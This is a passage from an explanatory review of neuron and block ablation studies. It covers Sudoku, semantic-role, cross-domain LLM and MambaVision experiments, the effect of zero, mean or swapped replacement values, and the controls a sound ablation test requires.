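Each of these neurons is selective for a cell rather than a digit. It raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount and hardly affects other cells. Earlier layers have already picked the digit. Just before the last block of neurons, the correct digit had the highest score of the nine in 98.77% of cases. Adding the same amount to all nine scores keeps that digit ahead within its cell and can raise it above moves elsewhere on the board.

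To test the neurons, they took 1,000 boards with two forced moves and ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, by fixing them at their average activation:

| Move | Change in score (logit) | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forced move whose neuron they ablated | −11.4 | −0.59 |
| Other forced move on the same board | +0.66 | Not reported |

A change of this size is nearly always decisive. If the two moves start with equal scores and nothing else competes, each has a probability of 0.5. These average changes would reduce the first move's probability to less than 1 in 100,000.

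The second move is a strong control because it comes from the same board and the same run of the model, so the puzzle's difficulty, the number of empty cells and the ablation are identical for both moves. If the ablation had disrupted the model generally, both moves' scores should have fallen. Probabilities would be a weaker test because they sum to 1, so when one move becomes less likely, others must become more likely. The second move's score could have fallen along with the first's, but it rose slightly, perhaps because of the rescaling that follows the last layer.

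Several features of the model and the task make a clean result more likely. The neurons sit in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for their loss, and most cells have only one such neuron. Sudoku also has exact rules, and the vocabulary has a separate token for every placement. Kniazev and Fijalkow note that they studied one architecture and one type of puzzle. They also measured only a single step. A model that skips one forced move can make another first and perhaps return to the skipped cell later, so the ablation might have much less effect on the share of puzzles solved.

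### Neurons for semantic roles

A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event, such as who acted or when it happened. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for neurons selective for such roles in four small language models trained on Wikipedia. They set the weights of these neurons to zero, then trained the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that are marked. If the answer is "the dog" and the model marks "the big dog", the shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8.

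The study reports F1 both for the role whose neurons they removed and for all questions together. The results for neurons selective for time were as follows, with changes in percentage points:

| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Change in F1 on time questions | Overall F1 before ablation | Change in overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.4 | 2.2% | −1.0 |
| 3.2 million | −4.9 | 6.2% | −0.2 |
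| 18.9 million | −2.4 | 7.6% | −0.2 |
| 56.7 million | −4.9 | 5.4% | +1.0 |

In the largest model, removing the time neurons lowered performance on time questions but improved overall performance. This pattern would explain how removing units can impair one behaviour while average performance appears unharmed. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that the time neurons suppress more common roles, so removing them improves performance on those roles.

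These results are too small to support a strong conclusion. The models answered very few of these questions correctly even before the ablation, although they scored 45% to 66% on the full test set. Each result also comes from a single training run. The test probably used 500 questions, 41 of them about time, and counted each answer as right or wrong, because time questions make up 8.2% of the data and every published score for them is a multiple of 1/41, to within rounding. If so, the drop of 4.9 points is a difference of two questions, and the overall gain of 1.0 point is a difference of five.

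Better evidence comes from the team's tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, each with five runs and a comparison with random neurons. The team trained a small question-answering layer, then removed neurons without any further training. In the smallest GPT-2, removing the neurons for agents, the people or things that act, lowered F1 on agent questions by 9.4 points, while removing random neurons changed it by 0.1. In the next larger GPT-2, removing the time neurons lowered F1 on time questions by 3.9 points, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. These results support the idea that removing a role's neurons damages performance on that role, but the team did not report overall F1 for these tests, so they don't show whether the average would have hidden the damage.

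The same tests weaken two of the paper's other conclusions. It describes time neurons as important at every model size, but in the smallest GPT-2, removing them lowered performance by only 0.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. It also concludes that agent neurons interfere in larger models, because removing them from the 56.7-million-parameter model raised F1 on agent questions by 14.4 points. But removing them from the larger GPT-2 and Pythia models made almost no difference.

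### More than a thousand neurons for a kind of task

Much larger models also show specific damage when researchers remove many neurons together. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two inputs by how strongly the model's preference between the answers depends on that activation.

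They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and disabled them during a different task by replacing their activations with those from the other input in the pair, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the second task was in the same domain and by 2.5 points when it was in another domain. Setting the activations to zero instead gave the same pattern with much smaller drops.

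| Domain | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The neurons from other domains are a stricter control than random neurons, because each set is equally large and matters for some task. Removing a random set might do little harm because most neurons don't matter for anything in the test.

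The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers written in digits or in words, so their sharing neurons is unsurprising. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of drop was not statistically significant.

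Removing more neurons did more damage but was less specific. In one 32-billion-parameter model, removing the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points elsewhere, while removing the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. Han and colleagues didn't test single neurons. They also chose neurons by their estimated effect on a task, as Bau and colleagues did for ski resorts, so the study doesn't show that the most selective neurons matter most.

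*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) first identifies neurons that are selective for a particular culture. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting these neurons to zero raised the loss most on texts from that culture.

### Specific and general damage

The Sudoku, semantic role and cross-domain studies all measure the target behaviour and something else under the same ablation, which helps distinguish the loss of one behaviour from general damage. Disabling a few neurons can cause either. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), disabling three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model made it answer simple factual questions with garbled characters. Someone who tested the model only on the capital of France could mistake these for neurons that store facts about capitals.

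Random controls can expose a similar mistake. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating targeted parts of a model's internal state lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but ablating random parts lowered it almost as much.

Filling one Sudoku cell is a far narrower behaviour than using language or reasoning about other people, so the Sudoku result is weak evidence about whether one neuron could control either of those. Even narrow behaviours don't always depend on one neuron in large models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues could remove any one of the six "an" neurons with almost no effect. Results from small models may not hold in larger ones even for the same behaviour. In the Pythia models, removing the agent neurons lowered performance by 8.3 points at 70 million parameters and 1.5 points at 160 million, and had no measurable effect at 410 million.

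## How much does the answer depend on how the unit is removed?

The value that replaces a unit's activation affects how much damage an ablation does and can change which units look important. Most of the experiments on image networks used zero, which is a normal value for a unit that is usually inactive but not for one that is always active.

### Zero, the mean or another input's activation

Researchers can replace a unit's activation with its mean over a set of inputs, or with its activation on another input, instead of setting it to zero. If a unit's activation is 5 on images of its class, which make up 40% of a test set, and 0 on all the others, its mean is 2.

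| Replacement | Change on images of its class | Change on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 0 |
| Mean | −3 | +2 |
| Activation from a random image | −5 or 0 | 0 or +5 |

In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, each way of replacing a unit's activation is a different dose. Replacing it with zero removes the unit's whole signal, while replacing it with its mean removes only the part that varies with the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. On images where the unit was silent, the mean adds a weak signal. Swapping in the activation from another image either changes nothing or supplies the full signal of the wrong image.

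Setting a unit to zero can exaggerate its importance if the unit is always active. If its activation is 11 on its class and 9 on everything else, zeroing it lowers the activation by at least 9 on every image, while replacing the activation with its mean changes it by only about 1. The later layers were trained with this activation near 10, so zeroing the unit could cause errors on every class even if the unit carries little information.

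*Unboxing the Black Box* describes another option, optimal ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss. If the loss rises even with this constant, the network must be using the variation in the unit's activation.

The choice between zero and the mean also affects the comparison between selective and unselective units. Setting a unit to zero can't affect classes for which it is silent, which limits how much removing a highly selective unit can lower overall accuracy. Setting it to its mean disturbs those classes too. Morcos and colleagues used zero when they compared units' selectivity with the damage from removing them, which may have made selective units look less important overall. Repeating the comparison with the mean would show how much the use of zero affected the result.

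### Why the mean did more damage on CIFAR-10

Morcos and colleagues compared the two replacements in another experiment. They removed more and more feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell significantly more when they used the mean, which they calculated separately for each position in the feature map. They also warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes could badly harm a network, but they did not test why the mean did more damage.

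One possible explanation is that many units output zero most of the time. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reports that more than 70% of activations were zero in many layers, and about 95% in some. For such a unit, zero is a common value and the mean may be an unusual one. In the example above, setting the unit to zero changes its activation on 40% of images, while setting it to its mean changes it on all of them. When many units are fixed at their means, the weak false signals this creates could add up.

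Which replacement makes the larger change depends on the measure. In the example, the average change is 2.4 with the mean and 2.0 with zero, but the average squared change is 6 with the mean and 10 with zero. The mean therefore does more damage only if the network is more sensitive to many small errors than to a few large ones. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing the two replacements separately for usually silent and usually active units. If it is right, the mean should do relatively more damage when the unit is usually silent.

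The result doesn't hold for every network. Amjad and colleagues found that in a few cases, small fully connected networks performed slightly better when removed units were set to their mean activation than when they were set to zero.

### Zero and the mean in language models

A reward model scores a chatbot's possible responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models to favour helpful responses, harmless ones or both. They used six base models and trained each of the 18 combinations three times. They then ablated the most active 10% of neurons and checked how often the model still scored the preferred response above the rejected one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

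Accuracy ranged from 48% to 68% when the replacement value was zero and from 7% to 79% when it was the mean. Each did more damage than the other in 9 of the 18 combinations, but the results varied more with the mean in 17. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore used zero for their other experiments. *Unboxing the Black Box* warns, however, that zero often gives noisy results because it can create unnatural disruptions.

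Stable results aren't necessarily more correct. In half of the combinations, using zero left accuracy within 3 points of 50%, so the results may have been stable because the models were close to guessing. Losing information should also push accuracy towards 50%, so it doesn't fully explain the 7% accuracy with the mean, where the model still strongly favoured the wrong response.

Han and colleagues object to setting a neuron's activation to zero because zero can lie outside its normal range, so a drop in performance may have nothing to do with what the neuron does. They therefore used activations from a nearly identical input with a different answer. They also tried all three replacements on the same neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

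| Domain | Swapped activation | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With every replacement, the neurons mattered more for tasks in their own domain, but the size of the drop varied widely, by a factor of eight for physical reasoning. This makes drops hard to compare between studies that used different replacements, even when the studies agree about which behaviour the neurons affect.

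### Would any disturbance of the same size do as much damage?

Whatever the replacement, an ablation disturbs the network, and some parts of a network may be fragile to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this in a family of image classifiers. The later layers of these classifiers contain two kinds of block, called Mamba mixers and attention mixers. For each patch of the image, a block produces a list of numbers, one per channel, and adds it to a running total that passes through the network. Replacing the block's output x with its mean x̄ changes the total by

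Δ = x̄ − x.

Kousar and Zia compared each ablation with random disturbances, called nulls, that they built from the same Δ. The shuffled null moves the numbers to different channels, using the same rearrangement for every image and patch. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), it might become (0, 2, 3, −1). The sign-flip null keeps each number in its channel but reverses the sign of about half of them, which might give (3, 1, 0, −2). Both nulls keep the size of the disturbance and where it enters the network, but remove its relationship to what the block computed.

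Each null has a weakness. Shuffling can put a large number in a channel where numbers are normally small, and sign-flipping leaves about half of the disturbance unchanged. The two nulls gave similar results, so it's less likely that either weakness explains them. Kousar and Zia also swapped in the block's output from another image. That replacement is more realistic, but the disturbance is about 1.4 times as large, so it isn't a size-matched control.

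The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the smallest model loses over 50,000 ImageNet images. The shuffled null figures are averages over ten random rearrangements.

| What they ablated | Real ablation | Shuffled null |
|---|---|---|
| Block L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Block L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| All six Mamba mixers | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention mixers | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Ablating L2B4 did the most damage of any single block, so an ordinary analysis would call it the most important, but a random disturbance of the same size did at least as much. After Kousar and Zia corrected for testing 12 blocks, only L3B3 did significantly more damage than its shuffled null, although seven other blocks did more damage than L3B3 when ablated.

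Ablating all six attention mixers together did about seven times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and far more than the null. This null used the same rearrangement for all the blocks in a stage, so that the disturbances would reinforce one another as much as those from the real ablations do. For pairs of blocks, however, such a control accounted for most of the extra damage. Among the four pairs with the strongest interactions, ablation did significantly more damage than the null for only one.

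The test can detect when content matters. In two classifiers without Mamba mixers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, some real ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than their nulls, respectively. Part of the difference from MambaVision is that single blocks matter less there. Ablating one lost 0.34 points on average in the smallest MambaVision model, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. As a share of the damage, the content-dependent part was about as large in the smallest MambaVision as in Swin-T, and much larger in DeiT-Small. The results therefore don't show that ablation damage is usually unrelated to content.

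Kousar and Zia also measured accuracy over all 1,000 classes together. A real ablation and its null could cause the same overall loss while harming different classes, so L2B4 may still matter for particular classes.

### From blocks to single units

The size and location of a disturbance can also matter when a single unit is removed. But a unit has only one channel, so a control can't shuffle anything within it. One alternative is to ablate other units from the same layer with similar average activations. Another is to shuffle the changes the ablation causes in the next layer's inputs. The random mixtures Zhou and colleagues used are a related control, but they don't keep the size of the disturbance fixed.

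Removing the same number of units from each group isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Tanwar and Atanasova compared the most active neurons with randomly chosen ones, but setting a very active neuron to zero makes a bigger change than zeroing a less active one. The greater damage from removing the most active neurons might therefore come partly from the size of the change, and not only from what those neurons do.

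One random comparison isn't enough either. For one Swin-T block, the estimated damage due to content was 1.65 points with a single rearrangement, but 0.32 when averaged over ten. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a similar problem with random sets of neurons, a few of which happened to include neurons that the model depended on heavily. In that study, for 8 of 16 textual constructs, removing a language model's neurons for the construct at the end of training did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets of the same size.

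### What a sound test needs

A test of whether a unit matters for a class should measure the damage to that class and to the others under the same ablation. Otherwise, general damage can look specific. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) looked for the parts of five language models that matter for each of six tasks. When they selected attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own set usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating another task's set did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on how they selected the parts. With individual neurons, a task's own set did far more damage than the other sets. The random control alone could not have shown which sets were specific to a task.

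The matched random control prevents a different mistake, attributing damage to a unit's content when any similar disturbance would have caused it, as with L2B4. The control should come from the same layer, disturb the network by a similar amount and include many random draws.

The test also needs one set of data for choosing the units or the class and another for measuring the damage, because the largest drops on any one set of images are partly due to chance. Li and Subramani, for example, used 1,000 examples to select parts and 200 others to measure accuracy.

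Showing that a unit does not matter also requires results for each class, because an average over hundreds of classes can hide the loss of one. The replacement value must differ from the unit's original activation, too. Suppose a unit is active on beach images but zero on ski resort images, where that zero helps keep the network's beach score low. Setting the unit to zero changes nothing on ski resort images, so it looks irrelevant to them. Replacing its activation with one from a beach image would reveal the effect.

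Finally, a unit may seem unnecessary because other units can substitute for it, so the test should also remove them together. In the smallest MambaVision, ablating one attention mixer lowered performance by about half a point on average, but ablating all six lowered it by more than 20 points. The joint ablation also needs a matched control, since removing many units can do damage regardless of what they compute.

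Researchers can't test every group of units, because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. They can start with the most likely substitutes, such as units with similar activity, but a negative result rules out only the groups they tested.
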